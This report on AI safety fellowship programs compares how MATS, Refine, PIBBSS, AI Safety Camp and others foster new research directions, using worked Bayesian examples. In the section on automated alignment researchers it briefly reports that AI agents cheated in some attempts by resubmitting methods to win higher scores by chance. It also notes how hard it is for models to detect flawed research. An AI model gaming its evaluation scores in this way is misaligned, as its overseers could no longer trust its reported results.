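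A fellow from the spring 2024 extension co-founded Decode Research, which builds interpretability tools, including tools for sparse autoencoders. These tools make it easier for others to join and test an established research direction. According to a survey response, Cadenza Labs, another alignment organization, probably would not have existed in any form without MATS.

These cases are not a fair sample, because the organizations people remember are the ones that lasted or did something unusual. A new research direction also doesn't need an organization. One respondent in 2024 had returned to a doctorate at Imperial College London and was trying to turn an idea from the 2023 extension into a thesis project. If that idea became a research direction, it would appear in MATS's totals as one more paper, and it might not appear at all if the thesis came out under the university's name.

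## How much a three-month project can say about a direction

A fellowship project can test a research direction only if its result would probably differ between a promising direction and a poor one. Even then, one success or failure is weaker evidence than it seems.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a direction has a 10% chance of being promising, meaning that several more years of work on it would pay off. If it is promising, a three-month project succeeds half the time. If it isn't, the project still succeeds a fifth of the time, because a lucky choice of data or a flaw in the experiment can make a bad idea look good. By Bayes' rule, a success raises the chance that the direction is promising to

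(0.1 × 0.5) ÷ (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.05 ÷ 0.23 ≈ 22%

and a failure lowers it to

(0.1 × 0.5) ÷ (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.8) = 0.05 ÷ 0.77 ≈ 6.5%

If 1,000 of these projects each tested a different direction, 50 of the 100 in promising directions would succeed, as would 180 of the 900 in poor ones. Most successes would therefore come from poor directions, and a funder who gave up on every direction after one failure would lose half of the promising ones. A funder who paid for an independent second project after each success would do better, because two successes in a row raise the chance that a direction is promising to 41%.

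How much anyone learns depends on the gap between the two success rates. The table compares the project above with three others, again using invented rates.

| Project | Succeeds in a promising direction | Succeeds in a poor one | Chance after success | Chance after failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The project above | 50% | 20% | 22% | 6.5% |
| The same project, by a fellow new to the subject | 25% | 15% | 16% | 8.9% |
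| A project almost sure to yield a paper | 90% | 85% | 10.5% | 6.9% |
| A theory problem too big for three months | 5% | 4% | 12% | 9.9% |

If a funder wants at least a 20% chance before paying for a larger study, only the project in the top row can lead to such a study. The almost certain paper could still give a useful warning if it failed, but it fails only about one time in seven.

### Beginners and short deadlines

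A beginner's mistake can hide a real effect or create a false one. Neel Nanda writes in *My research process* that too little skepticism "just feels like doing research", so the person making the mistake may not notice it. Junior researchers also often get stuck early, according to Nanda's *How I think about my research process*, because they think they should already have a clear hypothesis when they are still looking for the right question. A fellow who loses six weeks this way has half the program left to test anything. A good mentor can prevent some of these problems, which is a reason to trust a fellowship project more than a beginner's solo attempt.

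Theory needs more time and experience. *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* describes a MIRI project to clear up basic confusions about alignment. Apart from one person with a master's in physics, nobody on the team had more than a year and a half of research experience, and many had only done MATS. Nate Soares withheld most of his detailed ideas from the team because the ideas were close to insights that could make AI more capable, and he thought the team's chance of success was too low to justify the risk. It would be unfair to blame the research direction if a project failed under those conditions.

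Pressure to produce work that others can easily judge leads to more papers whose outcome was almost certain from the start. Nanda, who has supervised more than 20 papers, warns that people who aim for a conference paper from the outset may choose "questions that look good rather than being important".

### Failures that nobody reports

Suppose five fellows in different programs independently try the same direction. One succeeds and publishes, and the other four fail and don't publish. A reader who assumes the published project was the only attempt will put the chance that the direction is promising at 22%. Given all five results, the chance is 4%, lower than before anyone started.

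A lack of publications is also hard to interpret. If fellows have tried half of all such directions and published only their successes, a direction with no publications still has an 8.5% chance of being promising, only slightly below the original 10%, so the next fellow has little reason to avoid repeating a failed project.

Nobody seems to have counted how many fellowship projects disappear like this. In a survey cited by the Federation of American Scientists, 454 animal researchers estimated that half of experiments go unpublished, with negative findings among the main reasons. AI safety researchers can report such findings in a forum post, which takes less work than a journal article.

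Some fellows do publish their failures. Arya Jakkli, a MATS fellow in winter 2026, tested activation oracles, which are language models that answer plain-English questions about another model's activations. Their inventors had reported good results, largely on models that researchers had altered for the purpose. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli and colleagues tried more realistic tasks. When they asked an oracle what answer a model was about to give to an arithmetic problem, it kept replying 10 or 12, whatever the problem. It was little better than chance at spotting when a model had given in to a user's opinion, and about half of its answers in another test were too vague to be useful. The team called this "a meaningful negative update" on the tool, but admitted they might have tested it wrongly.

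They may have been partly right. Another MATS team, whose mentors included one of the tool's inventors, found in *Building better activation oracles* that the oracle tends to answer "no" by default. Its yes-or-no answers about caving were right only 50% of the time. But when the team measured how strongly the oracle leaned toward "yes", it ranked a case of caving above a case without it 83% of the time. The oracle also explained a model's reasoning better when it saw activations from 50 tokens (words or parts of words) instead of five, which was all it got in some of Jakkli's tests. The team then retrained the oracle, which made it much less vague but only slightly more capable.

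The failure that seemed to count against the tool was thus partly a fault in the test, which people could discover because Jakkli had published the details. The work also led to a conference paper, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, so a fellow can sometimes report a failure and still have something to show employers. Better-known researchers can get credit for failures too. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), a survey of the field, lists DeepMind's negative results on sparse autoencoders among the team's outputs.

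Smaller failures usually get less attention. *My Failed AI Safety Research Projects (Q1/Q2 2025)* (BorisTheBrave, 2025) collects mostly negative results from a sabbatical spent learning about AI safety, before its author joined MATS. The collection is useful, but it depended on one person's willingness to write up projects that didn't work.

None of the programs discussed here appears to publish a list of abandoned projects. AI Safety Camp comes closest, since it posts results project by project, as in *AI Safety Camp 10 Outputs* (2025). In 2023 it published summaries from all 14 of its teams alongside their proposals. Readers could see, for example, that a team led by Jeremy Gillen had planned to study variations of a known algorithm but spent most of its time on the foundations of agency.

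MATS already collects much of what such a list would need in its fellows' research plans and posters. According to MATS (2026), all 87 fellows in the winter cohort contributed to the poster session, whose categories add up to 54 posters. If MATS published the plans next to the posters, anyone could see which ideas fellows had dropped between the two. The list would still miss ideas that fellows dropped before writing their plans.

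*Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments*, which came out of discussions at MATS's fourth cohort, considers a registry where researchers would describe an experiment in advance and publish the result either way. It objects that a failed experiment gives readers almost no evidence unless they trust that the researchers were competent. Somebody would have to review the work, and good reviewers may have better uses for their time. It concludes that a registry is probably not worthwhile and suggests small grants for writing up negative results instead. A fellowship could get these results written up more easily than most institutions, because it already pays the fellow and the mentor already knows the work. One page written in the final week would be enough, if the mentor added a note on whether the idea or the execution was at fault.

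### What the extension phase adds

Nearly all the fellows in MATS's spring 2024 extension joined to continue their research. They generally felt they had only begun to build momentum in the ten-week main program and were far from publishable results. The extra months help explain why extension fellows publish more often, and can also make a result more informative.

Suppose a longer project succeeds 70% of the time in a promising direction and 10% of the time in a poor one. After a successful short project, the chance that the direction is promising is 22%. If the longer project also succeeds, that chance rises to 66%, and if it fails, the chance falls to 8.5%. A funder could reasonably act on either result.

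But MATS grants extensions to fellows rather than to research directions, and early judgments of people can be badly wrong. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, by Laura Thomas-Walters, describes how one senior researcher's ratings of 60 junior researchers changed over time. The average barely moved, but individual ratings often shifted by a point or more on a ten-point scale. The two strongest performers were first rated "somewhat above average" and "below average". Such errors do limited harm at MATS, which accepts most extension applicants, but early ratings of fellows are a poor basis for deciding which direction gets another year.

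A program can also save money by stopping sooner. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda recommends following one's curiosity for about two weeks, then finding an objective task that would show whether the discovery is real and useful. If it isn't, the researcher tries another approach or problem. For summer 2026, Nanda's MATS stream planned a five-week online exploration phase for about 32 people, about eight of whom would continue to the twelve-week program. This filter is much stricter than the extension, though both select people. In at least one write-up from the previous cohort's training phase, the fellows said they had no current plans to continue the work, which is useful information for anyone considering the same idea.

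### Which directions suit three months

Short projects work best when a fellow can start experimenting within a week or two and get results in days. Much research on small open models meets these conditions. Cunningham and colleagues could train a sparse autoencoder in under an hour, and fellows reproduced emergent misalignment in models small enough to run with little compute. Testing someone else's new tool, as Jakkli did, may suit a fellowship best. The tool already exists, its inventors have said what it should do, and an outsider has less reason than they do to hope it works.

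Three months can be enough for theory if the fellow already knows the mathematics and the question is narrow. Six of the winter 2026 posters at MATS were about agency. One team worked out the minimum a system has to know about the world before anyone can guarantee that it is safe, and another showed how an agent that distrusts its past or future selves can get stuck in a stable but self-punishing pattern. A fixed deadline is much less suited to inventing the right concepts or to any agenda that takes months to learn, like Kosoy's.

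*How (not) to choose a research project*, by three early MATS fellows in John Wentworth's stream, shows how ideas of this kind get dropped. They first wanted a general method for turning vague concepts, such as agency, into precise definitions. Wentworth called it the best idea he had heard yet, though according to a footnote it was among the first he had looked at and the others were even worse. They gave it up after some reading and a talk with Alex Turner. They dropped their next idea, a better version of information theory, when Eliezer Yudkowsky asked for a concrete example of how it would help solve alignment and they didn't have a good one. By week three they had settled on measuring how reinforcement learning changes a language model's weights.

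They recommend choosing a project that will be informative even if it fails, and their final choice fits that advice better than their two earlier ideas. But they dropped both because of conversations and reading, without testing either. Their account is a good guide to choosing a twelve-week project, but it is very weak evidence about whether those ideas could work with more time.

### AI agents that run the experiments

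Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that the field has "far more exciting research directions than researchers to work on them". If AI agents can run the experiments, a program could test more of those directions for the same money.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to mitigate ten known problems, including deception, jailbreaks and sycophancy (agreeing with users even when they're wrong). Chen did the work as an Anthropic fellow. For each problem, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier results, propose and write up a training method, then use it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes. The agents shared their results and a leaderboard.

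Each problem had three to five benchmarks that the agents could try to improve, plus one that they never saw. The score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(score after training − score before) ÷ (1 − score before)

For example, raising a score from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the gap. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method that made no progress on one of them scored zero overall. They also rejected methods that significantly harmed the model's general abilities.

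For all ten problems, the agents' top method also improved the model on the hidden benchmark. The methods that Chen and colleagues selected for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. About 2.4% of the 1,601 attempts involved cheating, mostly by resubmitting the same method to get a higher score by chance, but none of these became a reported result.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas for seven of the problems, spending up to eight hours on each. Chen and colleagues ran these ideas in the same way. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human ideas closed 20%, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*.

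The comparison favored the agents because they could learn from each attempt, while the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a result. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, which pushes it upward. Chen and colleagues don't treat the comparison as a direct contest. A fellow with twelve weeks to improve an idea would presumably do much better than someone with eight hours.

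Automated research could cost much less than a fellowship project. An earlier experiment in Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* cost about $22 per agent-hour, including model training. At that rate, five agents working for 48 hours would cost about $5,300, compared with up to $67,000 in stipend and compute for a technical project at MATS.

The agents' many attempts may not be independent, though. The same basic approach accounted for 98% of their methods on sycophancy and 95% on power seeking. If that approach is wrong for a direction, a hundred failures are little more informative than one. Chen and colleagues also ran agents that could use only ideas another model judged novel. In an open-ended audit, the resulting method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy. Starting agents with a human researcher's idea didn't improve their results, so fellows may add little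 by suggesting methods for problems that already have good benchmarks.

### Problems without a benchmark

The agents need a score to improve, and Chen and colleagues point out that new or rare failures may not have one. Nobody had a benchmark for emergent misalignment before February 2025 because nobody knew it existed, and an agent working through a list of known failures would have had no reason to look for it. Other failures may emerge too slowly for this method, appearing only after an AI has worked on its own for days.

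Without a good score, somebody has to judge whether the research is sound. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, worry that agents will produce convincing work with errors that neither people nor other agents notice, leaving everyone wrongly confident that a system is safe. Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026), in *Tampered ML*, tested how well models spot such errors using 1,858 pairs of experiment plans. Each pair had a plan based on a published paper and a copy with a planted flaw. Claude Opus 5 identified the sounder plan 77.9% of the time. Models tended to prefer flawed plans that looked more specific, transparent or conventional, and favoring conventional plans is a serious weakness in a judge of new directions.

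People have trouble checking the agents too. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three case studies at Arcadia Impact in which each run produced a couple of hundred batches of dense, technical output. Researchers who read it often came away with wrong impressions. The agents also tended to misunderstand a task's purpose when they had only a metric to go by.

Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and people then refine the most promising ones. Under that division of labor, a fellow would make better use of three months by turning a vague worry into something measurable than by proposing another training method. A good result might be a few clear examples of a failure and a test that skeptics accept, so that agents could start work the next day. If the fellow can't find such a test, it will be hard to tell whether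 the worry is confused or needs someone with more experience and a year to spend on it.

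## Whether programs built to start new agendas do better

Kidd and his critics argue mostly about who gets into programs like MATS and what participants work on there. Some people think the format itself hinders new research directions, and that these need programs designed to produce them.

Kidd agrees with part of this. In 2024 he gave $25,000 to PIBBSS, a program that brings researchers from other disciplines into AI safety. In *Why I funded PIBBSS*, he called MATS "far from the ideal training ground for Connectors", the people who sometimes start new lines of work. The main MATS program then lasted ten weeks, with an optional four-month extension, but he thought a Connector needs 12 to 24 months. MATS also chose fellows to suit established mentors rather than for their original ideas, and its milestones did more to build research skills than to help fellows spot gaps in the field.

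Working alone is also hard. According to Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment*, people in this field get most of their feedback by asking other researchers, and newcomers usually don't know any. Without feedback, it is hard to stay motivated or to tell whether the work is still relevant to alignment. A program for new agendas would therefore provide money, colleagues and criticism, and let participants choose their own research questions.

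### Refine

Refine was a 2022 program meant to start new research agendas. Adam Shimi ran it in London for Conjecture, the company that did the early work on sparse autoencoders. Participants got travel, housing and about $3,000 a month for three months, and they didn't have to work on Conjecture's research or Shimi's ideas. They were meant to spend the first month studying existing approaches and their assumptions, then two months proposing ideas, testing them and discarding most of them, until each participant had one that deserved about six more months of funding.

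For Refine, Shimi looked for "relentlessly resourceful thinkers with unorthodox shapes of minds" and wanted them to leave with agendas radically different from established ones. In Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine*, he gave the program zero out of five on that goal. Two participants were pursuing their own ideas, but these were fairly close to existing approaches. One was still working on an agenda, one had found a neglected opportunity in field-building, and one felt unready to work on alignment directly. Together they had published about 25 forum posts, and all five said Refine had helped them more than what they would have done otherwise.

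Shimi blamed much of this on how he had run the program. He had advertised on websites and chat groups for effective altruists and rationalists, so the applicants had similar backgrounds and were unlikely to include a linguist or sociologist. Most participants were strong in the traits that independent research requires, such as generating ideas and coping with insecure work, but each had at least one to improve. He also wished he had started with an overview of the field and exercises in finding holes in people's models of alignment.

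None of Refine's five participants opened a new direction, but that could easily happen by chance in such a small group. About 6% of the papers from the summer 2024 MATS cohort opened a new direction. If each Refine participant had the same 6% chance, all five would fail 73% of the time. Even with a 45% chance each, all five would fail about 5% of the time, so the result rules out only a very high success rate. One defender of Refine later called Shimi's standard a bit harsh, since even a well-run program would rarely find a genuinely new direction, but agreed that three months was clearly too short.

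Shimi assessed Refine only a few weeks after the cohort finished, which was also too early to see what others would take up. The Alignment Forum's *Refine* page includes posts by Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who later published a review of Timaeus's work in 2024. This doesn't show that Refine contributed to developmental interpretability, but such influence takes years to appear.

Shimi also came to doubt the goal of creating new research directions. He argued that it leaves the hard question of what would solve alignment to the next generation. He thought this could be reasonable for someone with no plan of their own, but he had one and wanted to work on it. He also expected MATS and PIBBSS to cover much of what Refine had offered. MATS did so only in part, because a year later its mentor list included none of the six theorists of agency it had named for winter 2022–23.

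### PIBBSS and the Iliad residency

Principles of Intelligence, formerly PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems), runs a three-month summer fellowship that pairs alignment mentors with researchers from fields such as neuroscience, evolutionary biology and economics. Fellows typically work at the doctoral level or above. When MATS scores applicants for empirical work, it counts research experience in a distant field at only 60% of its value, which means Principles of Intelligence is looking for people whom MATS would tend to screen out. For summer 2026, the fellowship offered $4,000 a month plus help with housing.

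The 2023 cohort had 18 fellows and 11 mentors, and a handful of the fellows had no mentor. Nora Ammann and Dušan Nešić write in *Retrospective* that they allowed this only when they were excited about the proposed direction and had evidence that the fellow could work independently. They thought it went well and could ease the field's shortage of mentors.

Some projects that summer were unlikely to have come from a machine-learning lab. Matthew Lutz, who had studied predatory army ants, tested whether groups of language models develop abilities that a single, stronger model lacks. Gabriel Weil, an assistant professor of law, proposed using strict liability and punitive damages to make AI companies pay for the risk of disasters too large to insure. Because no company could pay for such a disaster afterward, courts would charge it for the risk when a smaller accident revealed that risk. Weil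 published the proposal and moved into AI safety.

PIBBSS's *Retrospective* for 2024 covers 12 fellows, one of whom was a journalist preparing to write about AI safety. Seven of the other 11 worked on subjects that already had a literature in machine learning or alignment, such as sparse autoencoders, singular learning theory and chain-of-thought reasoning. The remaining four drew on less familiar subjects (cultural evolution, consciousness, measures of emergence and automated planning). If all four count as new directions or first tests, they make up 36% of the projects, compared with 24% of the papers from the summer 2024 MATS cohort. But reclassifying one project would change the PIBBSS figure by nine points, and most of the project descriptions are only a line or two long, so the gap is at best weak evidence that recruiting from other disciplines produces more new work.

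Outsiders can also join a crowded field. Matthew Clarke came from biomedical research and found that the entries in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary don't activate independently, although people had tended to assume they do. PIBBSS quotes a mentor who called some of the cohort's work "a 70th percentile paper in mech interp". That is a good result for someone changing fields, but it isn't a new agenda. PIBBSS said future cohorts needed a better balance of research directions.

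PIBBSS's best claim to a new direction is Adam Shai's work on computational mechanics, a theory from physics about what information a system must keep about the past to predict the future. Shai and others use it to study what language models represent internally. Ammann calls this a great example of the support PIBBSS can give, though she notes that the ideas were already relatively mature when they arrived. PIBBSS says its alumni founded Simplex, and MATS also lists Simplex among the organizations its own alumni founded. Finding people with unusual ideas is easier than teaching people to have them, and PIBBSS was useful here because it found someone who already had one.

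Others have also taken up computational mechanics. It was one of 35 subjects that PIBBSS and Iliad, an organization for mathematical research on alignment, suggested for a joint residency in January and February 2026. The six-week residency was mainly for people with a doctorate or equivalent experience in subjects such as mathematics and theoretical physics. Each resident received a mentor and $6,000 to $15,000, depending on seniority. Each was supposed to finish with a research proposal instead of a paper, and Iliad would then help them find funding for another 6 to 24 months.

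This design gives a new direction time to take shape before it has to produce results, and it leaves outside funders to decide which proposals deserve a proper trial. The pilot didn't require a new direction, though. The organizers marked 20 of the 35 subjects as already more developed and said that projects on these might involve joining an existing team. After the pilot, they replaced the residency with a month-long course and a separate three-month mentored fellowship, a format much more like MATS. The share of residents who won further funding would be the best measure of the pilot, but neither organization seems to have published it.

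### AI Safety Camp and AE Studio

AI Safety Camp gives its project leads more freedom than any of the mentored programs. Anyone with a project idea and some research experience can apply, and accepted leads choose their own teams and have three months for the project. The organizers say they ask applicants to explain how the project would help, in a way that makes sense under plausible assumptions, and that they may accept a proposal they don't yet consider a priority.

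This gives a chance to people whose ideas are stronger than their résumés. Tristan Williams, a project lead, doubts that SPAR would have accepted someone with so little experience, and says the camp judged the application largely on the idea. Chris Leong, another project lead, wants the camp to be stricter, because people new to the field need to learn how to tell whether a project would matter. Linda Linsefors, then one of the organizers, answered that whether a project would matter is already one of the main criteria.

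The camp is also very cheap, mainly because most participants work part-time and unpaid. For 2026, the organizers thought they could host 35 projects with $70,000 in donations and about $21,000 left over from earlier years, or $2,600 per project. The most MATS would now spend on one technical fellow's stipend and compute would pay for about 25 camp projects at that price. Remmelt Ellen reports in *11th edition of AI Safety Camp* that the fundraiser had brought in $45,115, which was enough for 25 projects but not 35.

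One paper from the camp helped start the study of goal misgeneralization, which many people now work on. Goal misgeneralization happens when an AI system stays capable in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. In one experiment, an agent learned to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. Evan Hubinger and others had already described this kind of failure in theory, so by the novelty test the paper was a first test of a stated idea. Years later, goal misgeneralization was among the more developed subjects at the Iliad residency.

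Most projects have had less influence. *AI Safety Camp 10 Outputs* lists 2025 projects ranging from a campaign to pause AI to an attempt to build an ideally virtuous AI system. One team compared recordings of human brain activity with the internal activations of GPT-2 and found small correlations that need more experiments. Leads can propose anything, but not all of them propose something new. At least two teams worked on sparse autoencoders, and another tested simple probes for detecting deception at the same time as Apollo Research and got similar results.

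The camp also reports how much money its projects raised afterward, which is more useful for judging a testbed than a publication or hiring rate. Eleven projects went on to receive a total of about $1.4 million in grants, so funders saw some early work and paid for more. Three of them got 83% of the money:

- Work on policy proposals for high-risk AI received $594,000.
- An attempt to show that nobody could keep artificial general intelligence safe received $305,000.
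- Work on modeling cooperation received $240,000.

Ellen, who helps run the camp, leads the second of these projects, so its grant is weaker evidence of how well the camp discovers newcomers' ideas. The camp doesn't report how many projects applied for funding and were turned down, and funders base grants on their existing opinions as well as on a project's results.

Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* estimated how many researchers the camp produces by following 101 participants from three camps. Of these, 21 had published nothing on AI or AI safety before the camp but did so afterward, not counting their camp project. Arb Research judged that eight of the 21 had plausibly changed careers because of the camp. It put the overall rate at 5–10% of participants and the cost at roughly $12,000 to $30,000 per new researcher.

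Those figures are uncertain. If only the four survey respondents who called the camp pivotal changed careers because of it, the rate falls to 1.6% and the cost rises to between $38,000 and $188,000. The camp's organizers commissioned the assessment from Arb Research, which they count among the organizations that grew out of the camp. Arb Research didn't judge the quality of anyone's research and found no comparable data for MATS, so its estimate can't show which program produces better research directions.

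AE Studio, a software company, has its own researchers, rather than fellows, work on ideas they think the field has overlooked, through an initiative called "Neglected Approaches". One of these ideas is self-other overlap, which borrows from the neuroscience of empathy. It trains a model to represent itself and others in similar ways, in the hope that the model will deceive people less. Kidd's *AI safety undervalues founders* lists the initiative as one remedy for a shortage of ideas. A company can keep its staff on one idea for years, but AE Studio has no cohort whose projects could be compared with those of a fellowship.

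### Room for independent work at Astra and MATS

Mentored programs have also started to include people who want to set their own direction. Astra's strategy and governance stream, which began in September 2026, is meant for future founders and people who can take charge of a neglected problem. Constellation says the organizations it hosts want people with strategic judgment and initiative, and that even candidates from established AI safety programs often lack these qualities.

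Constellation expects most fellows in its *Astra Fellowship Strategy and Governance Stream* to work with a mentor on topics related to the mentor's priorities. Only a few will do independent research, for which Constellation sets a high bar and mainly wants people who have already worked full-time in AI safety for several years. A newcomer with an unusual idea would probably still need a mentor who liked it. The stipend and length are the same as in Astra's empirical stream. The stream runs until February 2027, so it is too early to know what its fellows will start.

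Constellation's main example of what the stream could achieve comes from an ordinary mentored project. In Astra's first cohort, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean worked with Daniel Kokotajlo on a scenario of how AI might develop. The scenario became *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast published by the AI Futures Project, which former fellows helped found. This is good evidence that a mentor with an unusual project can use fellows to get it started, but much weaker evidence that fellows need an independent route.

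For one MATS cohort, Ngo chose fellows who seemed content to think without producing much. In November 2025 he wrote, "We'll see how that goes." He doesn't seem to have reported the outcome, though MATS listed a stream of his again for autumn 2026. Few papers from that group would be unsurprising given how he chose its members, and would not show that his approach had failed. A fairer check would be to ask the fellows and a few outside researchers, two years later, which of the cohort's ideas they still use.

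### Ideas that never meet a test

A common objection to these programs is that they produce many interesting ideas but test few. Some of the best support for this comes from Ammann, who co-founded PIBBSS and led it until 2024. In a comment on Kidd's post, she wrote that after two years she wasn't entirely happy with the program's research. She had seen many compelling theoretical ideas come to nothing "because they were lacking feedback loops" that would show researchers what to try next.

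She still thinks theory is worth funding, and wants theorists to look for ways to test their ideas early. She rates ideas on a scale similar to the one engineers use to rate how close a technology is to practical use. She would like PIBBSS to take ideas from levels 1–3 up to levels 5–7, where they have some evidence and can compete for support elsewhere. She also thought that 10–15% of a cohort should do experimental machine learning, partly so that theorists and experimenters would learn from each other. Above 20%, she would worry that the program was losing what made it different.

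Kidd also worried that PIBBSS might be moving toward mainstream interpretability, and urged it to remain a home for "weird ideas". His concern is reasonable, because ideas that suit existing models and tools are the easiest to test. A program that insisted on quick experiments would soon have many of the same projects as MATS.

But researchers can test an idea seriously without experimenting on a language model. In 2023, Martín Soto looked for a decision procedure that would stick to a good plan even after working out new logical facts. The resulting algorithm had many of the properties Soto wanted but lacked some important ones, and the project showed which of the desired properties conflict. Another fellow, Guillaume Corlouer, checked an assumption behind developmental interpretability. Singular learning theory describes an ideal learner, so Corlouer simulated ordinary training on very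 small models to see whether it behaved as the theory predicts. It did in some cases, but in others training seemed to get stuck where the theory didn't predict it would.

AI companies may not use an idea even after it has been tested. One commenter on Kidd's post argued that they rely on methods that work only if AI improves gradually, because those methods are much easier. Even good theoretical work for a faster transition might then go unused, unless it provided convincing warning of one or led to a method that was better than the easier ones at what they are meant to do. The commenter thought both were unlikely. On this view, a program for new agendas also has to persuade AI developers to use its work, which may be harder than finding the agenda.

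### Comparing the programs fairly

The programs differ in size, cost and seniority, and they report different things:

| Program | Who chooses the topic | Time | Reported outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refine, 2022 | Participant | 3 months | No radically new agenda among 5 people |
| PIBBSS, 2024 | Fellow, usually with a mentor | 3 months | Up to 4 of 11 projects new or a first test |
| PIBBSS and Iliad residency, 2026 | Resident, with a mentor | 6 weeks | Replaced by a course and a mentored fellowship |
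| AI Safety Camp, all years | Project lead | About 3 months, part-time | 11 projects with $1.4 million in later grants |
| MATS, summer 2024 | Usually the mentor, or both | 10 weeks, plus extension | 8 of 34 papers new or a first test |

Refine's results look less disappointing when adjusted for the program's size. The summer 2024 MATS cohort had about 90 fellows for ten weeks, or 900 weeks of work, and its papers included two new directions and six first tests. Refine had five people for about 13 weeks, or 65 weeks of work. At the MATS rate, it would have produced 0.14 new directions and 0.4 first tests. Even this comparison favors MATS, because many of its fellows also had an extension to finish their papers. Refine's stipends totaled only about $45,000, less than MATS might now spend on one technical project.

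PIBBSS has more money than Refine had. In May 2025, Open Philanthropy recommended three grants worth $1,686,290 for its fellowship, according to Longterm Wiki's *PIBBSS — AI Safety Summer Fellowship (2025)*. That would cover the stipends and compute for about 25 technical projects at MATS's current maximum, though PIBBSS presumably pays for staff and housing too. Its fellows are also more experienced than most newcomers. The typical fellow in 2023 had finished a doctorate or was close to finishing one, so if PIBBSS produces more new work, the fellows' seniority could explain it as well as the program's design could.

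The biggest problem with the comparison is that the programs were short. Kidd thought a Connector needs one to two years, but Refine and the PIBBSS fellowship lasted three months and the Iliad residency six weeks. A MATS fellow who gets an extension now has more time than participants in any of these programs had. Since January 2024, PIBBSS has also funded a few researchers at a time for longer through an affiliate program. The MATS Residency, with posts of up to two years, will be a much better test of whether people with their own agendas do more when they have enough time.
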